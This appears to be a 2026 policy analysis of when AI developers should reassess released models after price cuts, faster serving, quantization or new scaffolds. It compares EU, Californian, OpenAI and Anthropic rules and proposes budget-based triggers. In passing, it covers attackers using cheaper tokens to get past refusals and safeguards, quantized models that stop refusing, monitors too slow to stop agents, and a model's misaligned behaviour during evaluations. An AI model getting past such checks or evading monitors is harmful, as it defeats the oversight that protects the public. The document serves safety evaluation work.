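OpenAI's policy treats savings from quantization differently. If OpenAI has found that a model is below its High threshold, quantized versions ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This rule, which doesn't cover models at or above High, is the closest any of these policies comes to explicitly excluding cheaper serving.

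This rule is reasonable as long as the finding that the model is below High still holds. In Kadadekar's experiments, refusals collapsed in several 4-bit models while quality held up, but whether a model refuses to give dangerous help matters less for severe harm if it can't give that help. In the test case, the below-High finding comes from attempts of 10 million tokens, and the price cut is the reason to doubt it. A developer that quantized the model and also cut the price could satisfy the footnote for quantization without having considered the price cut.

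### OpenAI's framework for legal duties

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets the requirements of SB 53 and the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework remains in force. The newer document follows the Code closely, but its wording on reassessment is narrower than the Code's in several places.

| Subject | EU Code | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
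|---|---|---|
| Lighter tests | Developers "will" run them at appropriate trigger points | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |
| Examples of trigger points | Time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute, affordances | An updated model; reason to believe the risk has materially changed |
| Changes that can undermine a report | Capabilities, propensities or affordances, for example through training, tools or inference compute | Capabilities, through further training |
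| Changes in use | Any material change in use or integration | Use or integration into OpenAI's systems that materially increases risk |
| Incidents | Serious incidents and near misses, including those with similar models | A serious incident |
| Tests that no longer reflect real conditions | Listed as grounds for an update | Not listed |
| Every six months | Send an updated report, unless an exception applies | Decide whether to update the report |
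| Exception for an unchanged model | Capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Capabilities "have not materially changed" |

The last row matters most for the test case. If the January model has the same weights, OpenAI could reasonably conclude that the model's capabilities have not materially changed, in which case the framework would not call for an update. The Code would also require the company to consider affordances, and the threefold speedup would probably rule out the exception.

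The omissions don't release OpenAI from anything in the Code. The framework presents its reasons for an update as examples and doesn't exclude an increase in inference compute. It is also a public summary of the procedures OpenAI uses to follow the Code, so the Code's text remains the standard for compliance. But if OpenAI's staff work from the shorter list, they may never ask whether a serving change requires an update.

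Other wording in the framework could still cover the test case. OpenAI may run lighter tests when there is reason to believe that a model's risk has materially changed. A tenfold price cut could provide that reason, though the word "may" leaves the decision to OpenAI. The company also records the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for a model may no longer hold. If it recorded a price or a token budget among those conditions, the price cut would be grounds for an update under the Code, whatever examples the public summary gives.

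### Anthropic's move from regular tests to regular reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had a fixed schedule for testing. The first version, from September 2023, set a three-month interval between evaluations. The second version, from October 2024, called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated improvements made after training.

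Anthropic gave two reasons for the longer interval. It said that testing every three months had led teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones and better methods, and that its latest evaluations had finished three days late and were better for the extra time. The same review found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques such as best-of-N, which generates several answers and keeps the best. Such techniques show what a model can do with more inference compute, so if the schedule left no time for them, evaluators would get frequent results but learn little about the effect of a price cut.

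Neither version treated a lower price as a reason to test. But by Forethought's rule of thumb, users who spent all the savings from the price cut on longer reasoning would gain about as much as from a fivefold increase in training compute, which is more than the fourfold increase that required a new assessment. A price cut of about sevenfold would match the fourfold increase. The rule is rough, so this shows only that price cuts and increases in training compute can have effects of similar size.

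In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and replaced the testing schedule with Risk Reports. Under version 3.4 (2026), the company publishes a report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models, including old ones still on sale. This is broader than the EU's six-month rule, which applies only to a developer's most capable models.

A Risk Report is an assessment, but it doesn't necessarily require new tests. It has to present evaluations of each model and any other considerations that matter to the risk, and Anthropic expects to analyze similar models together. Anthropic could meet these requirements by citing January's results and explaining why the lower price does or doesn't change what they mean. The reports also have to explain why the benefits of the company's models justify the risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis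 of the rewritten policy, describes Risk Reports as setting out the company's reasoning for continued development and deployment, so the decision to keep selling a model at a tenth of its former price would belong in one.

The wait could last nearly seven months. Since July, a report has had to cover Anthropic's models and actions only up to a cutoff date no more than 30 days before publication. If the cutoff is September 1, the price cut comes on September 2 and the report appears on October 1, Anthropic may mention the cut but doesn't have to. The next report could appear as late as April 1.

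Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. Selling the January model for less would not meet this condition, because that model would already have been analyzed. This would be true even if users could afford to use the model more and achieved much more with it, because the policy applies to a model's capability when Anthropic deploys it, and the January model is already deployed.

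The rule for internal models depends on risk instead. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misaligned behavior or automated research, than any model it has already analyzed. Cheaper serving could add to those risks by letting the company use an unreleased model much more widely. Under the policy, Anthropic must also cover an internal model in its next Risk Report if it uses the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Cost may well determine whether such use is practical, so a serving change could affect Anthropic's duties for internal models more clearly than its duties for models it sells.

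Under a separate rule, once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must keep to that description or report any noteworthy change, usually in the next report. If it had described a limit of 200 requests a day and raised it to 2,000 when it cut the price, it would have to report the higher limit. The test case doesn't change rate limits, so this rule doesn't apply to it.

All of this is voluntary. Anthropic covers SB 53 and other legal requirements in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. The Responsible Scaling Policy describes what the company thinks developers should do beyond those requirements.

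### Changes made by somebody else

The test case assumes that the developer makes the change, but often another company makes it by writing a better scaffold or hosting an open-weight model for less. The January model's developer might then learn of the change only afterward.

The EU Code covers this situation better than the other documents. A material change in how people use a model or build it into other software is grounds for updating the Model Report, whoever caused the change, and the deadline starts when the developer becomes aware of the problem. In a full assessment, developers also have to test with scaffolds and tools like those already used with similar models, if they know of them and can't rule out that their own model will be used the same way. An outside host's price cut could therefore require a developer of open weights to do a new assessment, if the cut undermined the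 reasons in the developer's Model Report.

SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, so another company's scaffold would not by itself require a new report. OpenAI's promise to follow improvements in elicitation covers scaffolds that outsiders write, but it has no deadline. Under Anthropic's policy, the next Risk Report is the natural place to consider such scaffolds.

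### The answers for the test case

In the table, "duty" means that the document requires an assessment when its condition is met, even if the developer has to judge whether it is met. A "no" means that the document's wording doesn't cover the test case, though the developer could still choose to carry out a new assessment.

| Provision | Status | New assessment after the September change? | What could change the answer |
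|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, lighter tests | Duty for signatories, at trigger points they choose | Only if the developer's own trigger points cover it | A trigger based on time, speed or affordable budget |
| EU Code, outdated Model Report | Duty for signatories | Yes, if the January reasoning depended on the old price, speed or budget | An earlier test that already covered 100 million tokens |
| EU Code, six-month update | Duty for signatories, for their most capable models | Probably yes, because speed has changed | Better models from the same developer, or one due within a month |
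| SB 53, transparency report | Legal duty | Probably no | A substantial modification of the model |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Company policy | Possibly; the Safety Advisory Group decides | Evidence that a report on capabilities or safeguards no longer applies |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, six-month check | Company policy for meeting legal duties | A decision on whether to update, but probably no update | A finding that capabilities have materially changed |
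| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, lighter tests | Discretion | Optional | Nothing in the text makes them compulsory |
| Anthropic, Risk Reports | Voluntary company policy | Yes, within about seven months, but not necessarily with new tests | Withdrawal of the model from sale before the next report |
| Anthropic, analysis between reports | Voluntary company policy | No | A new model that is significantly more capable |

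## Can one evaluation cover future prices?

Under the EU Code, the September price cut would be much weaker grounds for a new assessment if the January test had already covered attempts of 100 million tokens. A developer could therefore test before release using the budget that attackers will be able to afford later. Cerruti supports this approach in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, arguing that a model that seems safe in a limited test may become unsafe when attackers spend more, for example by generating many versions of a prompt or using other models to improve an attack.

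### How far ahead to test

The evaluator has to multiply the number of tokens an attacker can afford today by the factor by which the price will fall while the result is meant to hold. If the price halves every six months and the result should hold for a year, the price falls to a quarter, so the test needs four times as many tokens. For the attacker with $100, that is 40 million tokens per attempt. The evaluator has to pay January's price for those tokens, so 50 full-length attempts cost $20,000 instead of $5,000.

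| Price fall | Tokens per attempt, to cover one year | Cost of 50 attempts | Tokens per attempt, to cover two years | Cost of 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% a year | 11.6 million | $5,800 | 13.5 million | $6,800 |
| Half every six months | 40 million | $20,000 | 160 million | $80,000 |
| 13-fold a year | 130 million | $65,000 | 1.7 billion | $845,000 |

The first rate is the average that Zhang and colleagues found for unchanged weights, and the last is Roodman and Bye's figure for a fixed level of capability. The costs are upper limits, because an attempt that succeeds early uses only part of its budget. A single fivefold price cut like o3's would exceed a fourfold margin. But a developer that sets its own prices can test for the lowest price it expects to charge instead of relying on averages.

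Testing ahead becomes more expensive relative to repeated testing as the period gets longer. Suppose the developer instead ran the $5,000 test in January and tested again just before each halving, at the budget attackers could afford after it. Each new test would cost $10,000. The total would be $25,000 over one year, slightly more than the $20,000 for testing ahead, but $45,000 over two years, compared with $80,000. These figures leave out staff time, which repeated tests would increase.

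Attackers may spend their savings on more attempts instead of longer ones. In the earlier example, the developer needed 58,000 clean tests to show that an attacker with $100 had less than a 5% chance of success. Covering a year in which the price halves twice would take about 234,000 tests, which would cost $23,400 at the original price of 10 cents each.

### What evaluators use now

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with several kinds of limits. Other evaluators set their limits in tokens or hours. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the limits for a METR benchmark of AI research tasks.

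| Evaluator | Test | Budget and attempts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ExploitBench, 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine | Several levels of reasoning effort; five attempts per flaw, with their achievements combined |
| OpenAI | ExploitGym, 869 challenges based on known flaws | A cap on tokens but none on time; success plotted against tokens |
| OpenAI | SRE-Bench, reverse engineering of software | Results for one attempt and for the best of four |
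| OpenAI | Attacks on a real browser and operating system | "Ultra" effort with up to 64 helper agents; successes after 12 to 29 hours |
| McFadyen and colleagues at AISI | 71 short cyber tasks | 50 million tokens; five attempts per task |
| McFadyen and colleagues at AISI | The Last Ones, a simulated network attack | 100 million tokens; five attempts |
| METR, described by Hugging Face | RE-Bench, seven AI research tasks | Eight hours on one to six H100 chips |

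The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model thinks. It is hard to convert into an attacker's budget because the same setting uses more tokens on some tasks than on others. OpenAI runs its capability tests at the maximum setting, and for GPT-5.6 it published a curve across effort levels instead of a single score.

The effect of the effort setting varies by model. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 11.5% on a hard coding benchmark at low effort and 30.9% at maximum, while GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% to 6% throughout. But Fable 5 did best on one benchmark at high effort, not maximum, according to Anthropic's correction to the model's system card. An evaluator seeking an upper bound therefore has to try more than one setting.

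None of these developers appears to have published a new dangerous-capability test of a released model because the model had become cheaper or faster. The closest case is GPT-5.5 Pro, which is GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses more parallel compute. OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as good evidence about Pro, but tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could materially change the risk. It had not rerun its safety evaluations for the equivalent version of GPT-5. OpenAI thus accepts that extra inference compute can change the risk from the same weights, though it tested Pro at launch, not after a later change.

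Google gave its high-compute Deep Think system a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*. The Decoder reported that "exceptional differences" from earlier models had led to a full review under Google's safety framework. Deep Think was also a new release. For models already on the market, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) mentions adding new evaluations "as the model is improved or revised", which doesn't obviously include a price cut.

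In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from very low to low, citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Outside evaluators have also gone back to older models. McFadyen and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, alongside models from 2026 at budgets far above the usual ones. They were studying the effect of budget, but a developer could run the same kind of test after a price cut.

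### Finding a large enough budget

If a model's results stop improving at some budget, a test at that budget also covers longer attempts, whatever they cost in future. AISI now evaluates leading models at several budgets and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach, meaning the number and difficulty of the tasks it can solve, has stopped rising. To exclude lucky successes, McFadyen and colleagues count a task only if the model solves it in at least two separate attempts.

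They also test whether an average score has leveled off. They subtract the score at half the largest budget from the score at the full budget, then divide by 0.3 (the base-10 logarithm of 2) to get the gain per tenfold increase in budget. They count a curve as level if that gain is below 1 percentage point. By this test, all ten models were still improving on AISI's short cyber tasks at 50 million tokens, and three of the five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million. Today's leading models therefore probably need a budget above 50 million tokens for their scores on short cyber tasks to level off.

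A few results can change whether a curve counts as rising. AISI's 71 short cyber tasks, with five attempts each, give 355 runs per model. A gain of 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens is only 0.3 points per doubling, or about one of those runs. Two extra successes between 25 and 50 million tokens would make the curve count as rising. With fewer runs, a curve could easily look level by chance.

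A curve can also level off because the test has no harder tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest effort OpenAI tried, so a larger budget could not have raised its score. OpenAI thinks the model may have seen some of the flaws in training, which would inflate the score. The evaluator needs tasks that the model can't yet solve to find out whether a larger budget would help.

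### Forecasting from cheaper runs

AISI is also developing ways to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs, but considers it an open question whether this will work. The simplest method is to extend the curve of scores against token budget. In AISI's earlier example, a model scores 5% at 2 million tokens and gains about 18 points per tenfold increase. It would score about 18% at 10 million and, if the trend continued, about 35% at 100 million. An evaluator who trusted that forecast could stop runs at 10 million tokens instead of 100 million.

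An evaluator can check such a method on runs that have already finished. For example, it could fit the curve to the first 5 million tokens of each run, predict the score at 50 million and compare the prediction with the actual score. If the predictions were accurate for several models, the evaluator would have some reason to extend results from 50 million tokens to 500 million.

A method that worked for older models could still fail for a new one. AISI had estimated that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, it found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Jorgensen and colleagues also found that forecasts are weakest for tasks that only the newest model can solve. In the running example, a single success in 50 attempts gives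 almost no information about the slope of the curve.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

Evaluators can also save money by running fewer attempts where the result is already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, free software for doing this. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains the method.

As results come in, the software estimates the model's success rate and a credible interval, a range that should contain the true rate with a chosen probability (97% by default). It stops testing when this range is narrower than a set width, or when more data barely narrows it. It applies both rules separately to the repetitions of each task and to the whole group of tasks, so an evaluation can stop repeating an easy task and continue with one whose success rate is still uncertain. Tasks have to come in random order, or the early results could be misleading.

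Pilditch tried this in nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned runs. The software would have skipped 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the average score by 0.6 points out of 100. In the pass-or-fail tests, it would have skipped 73% of runs on average. With that saving, a test with four times the budget would cost about 8% more than the original test with no runs skipped (4 × 0.27 = 1.08).

Dangerous-capability tests would probably save less, because they often have fewer runs and rarer successes. As a safeguard, the software treats the range as five times as wide as it is when the estimated success rate is below 1%. None of the nine settings had a rate that low, so Pilditch tested this safeguard separately. The January rate of 2% would not activate it. Pilditch's trial required a range narrower than 5 percentage points. At a 2% success rate, that would take roughly 150 attempts, so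 the rule would have saved nothing in a test of 50. A range 5 points wide also can't reliably distinguish a 1% success rate from 4%.

Pilditch also found in simulations that ranges meant to contain the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. An evaluator can reduce this risk by first running optstop in "shadow mode", which records when it would have stopped the test but lets the full test continue. Even when optstop works well, it only reduces the number of runs, so the evaluator still has to decide how long each run should be.

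### Who can afford larger tests

Hugging Face reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. That is $1.84 per run, or about $4,400 per model. Running everything eight times for more reliable results would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. If every run also used four times the budget, the cost would rise to about $142,000 per model.

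A large developer can afford that. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a leading model at $50 million to $100 million, so the larger test would add less than 0.3% to that cost. OpenAI already spends more on testing safeguards. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used the equivalent of about 200,000 A100 chip-hours, not counting the models that carried out the attacks. Hugging Face's rates are $1.50 an hour for a less powerful chip and $2.50 for a more powerful one, which suggests that this part of the search cost roughly $300,000 to $500,000. But Hugging Face says that universities, government institutes and journalists often run out of money before they run into technical problems.

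Evaluators also have limited time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers were getting far less time to study models before release, while the cost of computation was rising sharply. Astra needed 29 hours for its first successful attack on a browser, so an attempt using four times as many tokens at the same speed would take nearly five days.

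The usual ways of shortening a benchmark don't help much. Evaluators can often rank models on question-and-answer tests with a hundredth of the usual computation. For agents, Hugging Face reports that keeping only the tasks earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time reduces the computation by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. This preserves the ranking but discards the tasks that almost no agent can do yet, which are the ones a larger budget might make possible.

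Cottier observed in 2025 that new capabilities are expensive to test thoroughly when they first appear, but soon become cheap. An evaluator who waits will pay less, but by then many more people will be able to use the capabilities, and there will be little time to prepare. In the example where the price halves every six months, 50 attempts of 40 million tokens cost $20,000 in January and $5,000 a year later. By testing in January, the developer pays $15,000 more but learns about the danger a year before the attacker with $100 can afford one such attempt.

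### Better scaffolds and new tools

Testing with a larger token budget can account for some later improvements in scaffolds. If a new scaffold lets the model do the same work with a quarter of the tokens, the effect is similar to a fourfold price cut, and a test that allowed for such a cut may already cover it. But scaffolds can differ by more than that. Hugging Face cites a comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations. If the developer tested with an inefficient scaffold, a better one could use up the test's whole margin for price cuts before the price changed.

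Other scaffolds let a model do things it could not do without them, however many tokens it used. McFadyen and colleagues regard their results as a lower limit because they used one fairly simple scaffold and did not try more elaborate methods, such as having the software branch into several lines of attack and check each one. An evaluator can include the best scaffolds available at the time of the test but not those written later.

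New tools present the same problem. In one of its biology tests, OpenAI gave Astra access to specialized models for analyzing proteins and genomes. A better specialized model could appear a year later and let Astra solve problems it could not solve in the original test. Testing Astra with more tokens before then would not reveal this gain.

### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't base its test budget on its own prices, because other companies will also serve the model. If the January model were open-weight and its cheapest host undercut the developer by the typical factor of 3.7, $100 would buy 37 million tokens there instead of 10 million. If that host's price then halved twice over a year, $100 would buy 148 million tokens, nearly 15 times the tested budget. Someone with their own chips pays for hardware and electricity instead of tokens and can leave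 a job running for weeks.

The test also has to include running the model without safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that developers should report results both with and without safeguards, because the results without them show what an attacker could do after a jailbreak, further training or theft of the weights. For an open-weight model, the results without safeguards are more relevant, since users can remove the refusals.

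The hardest choice is how long the result should hold, because the developer can't withdraw the model once people have copied it. If the price halved every six months for five years, the test would need to cover 1,024 times as much model use as an attacker can afford today. In practice, newer models should shorten the period that matters. Leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so after a year or two most attackers would probably have a better choice than the January model. A developer could reasonably test for that period, but it would be relying on a forecast of other companies' releases. If the model remained the best available for one particular kind of attack, its risk could keep growing after that period, and the developer could no longer raise the price or limit attempts.

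## Which changes should reopen an evaluation?

Even an extensive test covers only a limited range of prices, speeds and scaffolds, so a developer has to decide which changes would make it test again. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the training-compute thresholds in EU, US and UK policy and found that none attaches a duty to inference. The EU Code mentions inference compute but leaves developers to choose many of their own triggers.

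### What researchers have proposed

*The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, uses "evaluation staleness" to mean that a test at a fixed inference budget doesn't measure what a model can do when people later run it with a larger one. The paper proposes three reforms. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget per call that their service allows, and provide signed technical specifications and logs that auditors can check. Evaluators would then run dangerous-capability tests at several budgets, up to that maximum. For high-risk applications, companies would also log the model's full reasoning and let auditors see it on request. All three requirements could become technical annexes to the EU Code.

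A budget declaration would show a higher reasoning limit but not the September price cut, because the cut leaves the largest budget per call unchanged while letting an attacker buy ten times as many calls for the same money. Caparelli Piochi points out that a single agent task can involve hundreds of calls, so the total budget per task is more useful to declare.

Outsiders would also struggle to verify such declarations. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference, and found that companies already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. But those ratings hold only if the company serving the model cooperates and its users have limited skill. For open-weight models, *The Inference Gap* proposes only a disclosure in the model's documentation, because the developer doesn't control the hardware.

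*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the research center GovAI, covers a wider range of changes. It defines "non-model gains" as improvements that don't come from the base model, such as more inference compute, better scaffolds, or access to restricted assets like classified data. In one example, a new method of combining many answers let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model match OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort.

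Since nobody can test a model with unlimited resources, they suggest asking what someone with given resources could get from it in a given time. They also suggest that developers watch agent leaderboards and code-sharing sites, and reassess released models when new techniques appear. They consider the objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold or budget can achieve. They reply that more people can reach dangerous capabilities as the necessary resources shrink, even if the most capable systems improve no further.

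A third approach comes from safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one with explicit assumptions, including a buffer for a year of expected gains from better scaffolds and prompts. The developer has to prepare a new safety case once the model's gains exceed the buffer. The sketch doesn't mention price, but a developer could add a price assumption in the same form.

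*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to refusals, filters and bans. A red team, people hired to get past the safeguards, keeps working after release. The developer uses the results to estimate the risk a month ahead and must act before the estimate exceeds a set limit. The month represents the time the developer needs to fix a problem, though the paper calls this figure arbitrary.

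All of these proposals treat an evaluation as valid under certain conditions, and call for another when those conditions no longer hold.

### Comparing the tested and affordable budgets

None of the papers turns this idea into a calculation for price cuts, and no developer or regulator is known to use the one below. Dividing the attacker's money by the price gives the budget the attacker can afford. Dividing that by the tested budget shows whether the test still covers what the attacker can buy.

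Suppose a developer tested attempts of up to 100 million tokens and is worried about an attacker with $1,000. At $10 per million tokens, the attacker can afford 100 million tokens, so the test covers the longest attempt they could make. If the price falls to $2, the attacker can afford 500 million, five times the tested limit. The developer should then reopen the evaluation unless capability had already stopped rising with more tokens.

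On the day of release, the developer can also calculate the price below which its test will no longer be sufficient. Here that price is $10 per million tokens ($1,000 divided by 100 million tokens), so the test has no margin. A test at 400 million tokens would have been sufficient until the price fell below $2.50. The developer could write the threshold price into its safety case.

The calculation should use the lowest price an attacker can get, including discounts for batch jobs and repeated input. For example, halving the price of overnight jobs would let an attacker who can wait run twice as much for the same money, even if the list price stayed the same. For an open-weight model, the calculation should use the cheapest host's price.

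Time can limit the attacker too, as Goemans and colleagues' question implies. An agent that processes 500 tokens a second, including text it rereads, can get through about 300 million in a week. An attacker who has only a week could not use all 500 million tokens that $1,000 buys at $2 per million. If the service became three times as fast, the agent could process about 900 million tokens, and money would again be the limit. The number of tokens an attacker can use is therefore the smaller of what their money and time allow, so faster serving can expand what a model can do for them only if they were short of time.

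A new test of 50 attempts, each limited to $1,000 of tokens, costs at most $50,000 at any token price, since a lower price just allows longer attempts for the same money. The developer may not have to start again. If 40 of the original 50 attempts failed at 100 million tokens and the developer saved their state, it could continue them to 500 million for at most $800 each, or $32,000 in total. This works only if the agent didn't plan its work around the original limit.

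Nobody knows how much money attackers have, so Clymer and colleagues define the attacker they are concerned about as a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. That budget buys up to 3 billion tokens at $10 per million, or 15 billion at $2. Running fifty attempts at the full budget would cost $1.5 million, so few evaluators could directly test the longest attempt this attacker could make.

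The attacker's budget matters more for the size of the original test than for the timing of the next one. If the original test covered exactly what the assumed attacker could afford, a fivefold price cut leaves it five times too small, whether that budget is $1,000 or $30,000. If the developer assumed $1,000 and the real attacker has $30,000, the test was already too small before the cut. A developer should therefore state the budget it assumed, so that others can repeat the calculation with a different one.

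### When the capability curve is already flat

Some evidence supports an exception when the curve has flattened. In a post for a MIRI fellowship, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla found that benchmark scores leveled off beyond some token budget in every release period. In most periods, the run that used the most tokens did not get the highest score. However, the post's trend lines average the best models at each budget, so they can't show that a particular model has leveled off on a particular harmful task. The leading models AISI tested were all still improving on short cyber tasks at 50 million tokens.

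McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as level if it gains no more than 1 point per tenfold increase. On such a curve, a fivefold price cut would add at most 0.7 points, and few developers would need a new test to find so small an effect. AISI's example model gains about 18 points per tenfold increase, so the same cut would add almost 13 points.

Before using the exception, the developer should check that the test included tasks the model still fails, and that the model failed them because it got stuck, not because it ran out of tokens. The exception applies only to capability. An attacker who gains nothing from longer attempts can still use the savings to make five times as many attempts to get past the model's refusals.

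### A response to each change

Most changes affect only part of an evaluation, so rerunning every test each time would be wasteful. An evaluation can be separated into capability (what the model can do), behavior (whether it does things its user didn't want) and safeguards. The developer can also respond to a change with less than a full evaluation. In a paper check, the developer recalculates the risk from existing results without running the model. A short re-test repeats only the part that may have changed, while a full evaluation covers all three parts with fresh elicitation.

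| Change | First response | Part to examine | What would call for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price increase | Nothing | None | Nothing |
| Price cut | Paper check | Capability and safeguards | An affordable budget above the tested one, unless the curve is flat |
| Exact speed-up | Equivalence check, then a paper check | Safeguards, especially monitoring | Agents that act much faster than people or monitors can respond |
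| Approximation, such as 4-bit weights | Short re-test | Behavior and safeguards | Fewer refusals, or outputs that differ widely from the original |
| Higher rate limits | Paper check | Safeguards | Reliance on bans or filters that the developer has not tested at the new rate |
| Longer context or higher maximum reasoning | Short re-test at the new maximum | Capability, and behavior in long runs | Success on harmful tasks that the model used to fail |
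| Higher default reasoning, same maximum | Paper check | Behavior in ordinary use | Signs that misbehavior increases with reasoning |
| Better scaffold | Short re-test on tasks the model failed | Capability | Success on a new kind of harmful task |
| More agents | Paper check | Behavior and safeguards | Agents that share messages or code, or too few people to review their work |

These responses are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections, and reasonable evaluators could move some of them up or down by a level. Approximations get a short re-test by default because benchmark scores don't reliably show whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The re-test can usually pay less attention to capability, since rounding a model's weights is unlikely to add any. But if the developer uses the savings to lower the price, that change needs its own check.

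A calculation is often enough to assess a change in rate limits. In the earlier example, raising the limit from 200 requests a day to 2,000 would increase one account's chance of at least one failure in a week from 34% to about 98%. The developer can tell without running the model that the higher limit would require another safeguard.

A higher maximum for reasoning or context deserves more caution than a price cut because it may let people do something they could not do before at any price. Goemans and colleagues mention that a company could adopt a policy of extra review for models deployed with extended reasoning. If users could already choose the higher setting and the developer only makes it the default, the earlier test should still cover what an attacker can do.

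New scaffolds appear constantly, but Goemans and colleagues observe that most systems built on leading models don't extend what the models can do, and that common tools and prompts don't change the safety judgment. Evaluators can treat a scaffold that only saves tokens as a price cut in the budget calculation, but they need new evaluation runs if a scaffold lets the model solve tasks it previously failed.

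The paper check has to combine every change since the last test. For example, a developer might halve its price per token while a new scaffold halves the tokens needed for each task. Together, these changes cut the price of a task to a quarter, so a test with a threefold margin would cover either change alone but not both.

In the September example, an attacker with $100 can buy 100 million tokens, ten times the tested budget, and the January results can't show that the curve is flat. The developer should therefore run new attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Fifty would cost at most $5,000, the same as the January test. The developer should also recalculate the risk that repeated attempts will get past the safeguards. If the service becomes three times as fast, the developer should check whether its monitors can still stop an agent in time. It would need a full evaluation only if the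 new attempts succeeded often enough to approach the capability threshold, or if one of the other checks revealed a serious problem.

### Chemicals: more data as production grows

European law already requires more safety data on an unchanged chemical when a company makes or imports more of it. Under *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must submit information about its properties. The requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. At the two highest levels, the company must also propose further tests. When its quantity reaches the next level, the company must immediately tell the European Chemicals Agency what additional information it would need.

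The original law required companies to update their registrations "without undue delay", but many did not do so reliably. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1435* (2020) therefore added deadlines. If a higher tonnage requires new basic tests, the company has three months to start negotiating a contract with a laboratory, and must update its registration within three months of receiving the final reports. New uses and new knowledge about risks have their own deadlines. A fall in tonnage has no deadline because a late update would do no harm, and an increase in the price of serving an AI model needs no new test for much the same reason.

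AI developers could borrow both the wide steps and the deadlines. If only each tenfold fall in price triggered a new evaluation, a model would have to become a thousand times cheaper to trigger three. The steps would have to start from the tested budget, though, because if the test left no margin, a fivefold price cut can let users run the model far more than was tested for the same money. A promise to reassess a model "as needed", as in OpenAI's policy, has the same weakness as "without undue delay" did.

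The comparison with chemical tonnage best fits a rise in ordinary traffic and is weaker for deliberate attacks. Making more of a chemical exposes more people to it without making each gram more toxic, so the earlier tests remain correct. But when one person can afford a larger budget, a model may become able to do something new, so the earlier result may no longer describe what that person can do with it.

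An AI developer can count the tokens it sells, just as a chemical company can count the tonnes it makes, but the developer may not know which accounts belong to the same attacker. REACH counts tonnage separately for each company, so several companies can each stay below a threshold while their combined output exceeds it.

### Nuclear plants: which changes need approval

The American rule for nuclear plants is based on the change rather than the quantity. Under 10 CFR 50.59, reproduced in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, an operator may alter a plant without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) unless the change affects the technical specifications in the plant's license or meets one of eight criteria. Four of these concern "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of accidents, or in the likelihood or consequences of equipment failures.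 The others cover new types of accident, equipment failures with new results, limits on the barriers that contain radioactive material, and changes to the methods of analysis. The operator must keep a written evaluation explaining why each change did not need approval.

The NRC's experience is relevant to the objection that triggers would be too frequent. An earlier version of the rule required approval for a change if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased" at all. NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that introduced the current criteria, concluded that strict readings of the language on probability had created a significant burden "with no clear safety benefits". The NRC also agreed that a change doesn't increase the consequences of an accident if the plant stays within the values assumed in its original safety analysis.

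A tested budget can work the same way. List prices for a typical model version change nearly twice a year, but a developer that tested at four times the affordable budget can ignore every price increase and any series of cuts that leaves the price above a quarter of its original level.

The NRC also made the meaning of "minimal" depend on how close a plant is to its limit. A minimal increase in the consequences of an accident can be no more than 10% of the remaining margin, and some accidents also have stricter guideline values. In one of the NRC's examples, a change would raise the radiation dose to control-room staff after an accident from 4 to 4.5 rem. The limit is 5 rem, so the margin is 1 rem and the largest increase allowed without approval is 0.1 rem.

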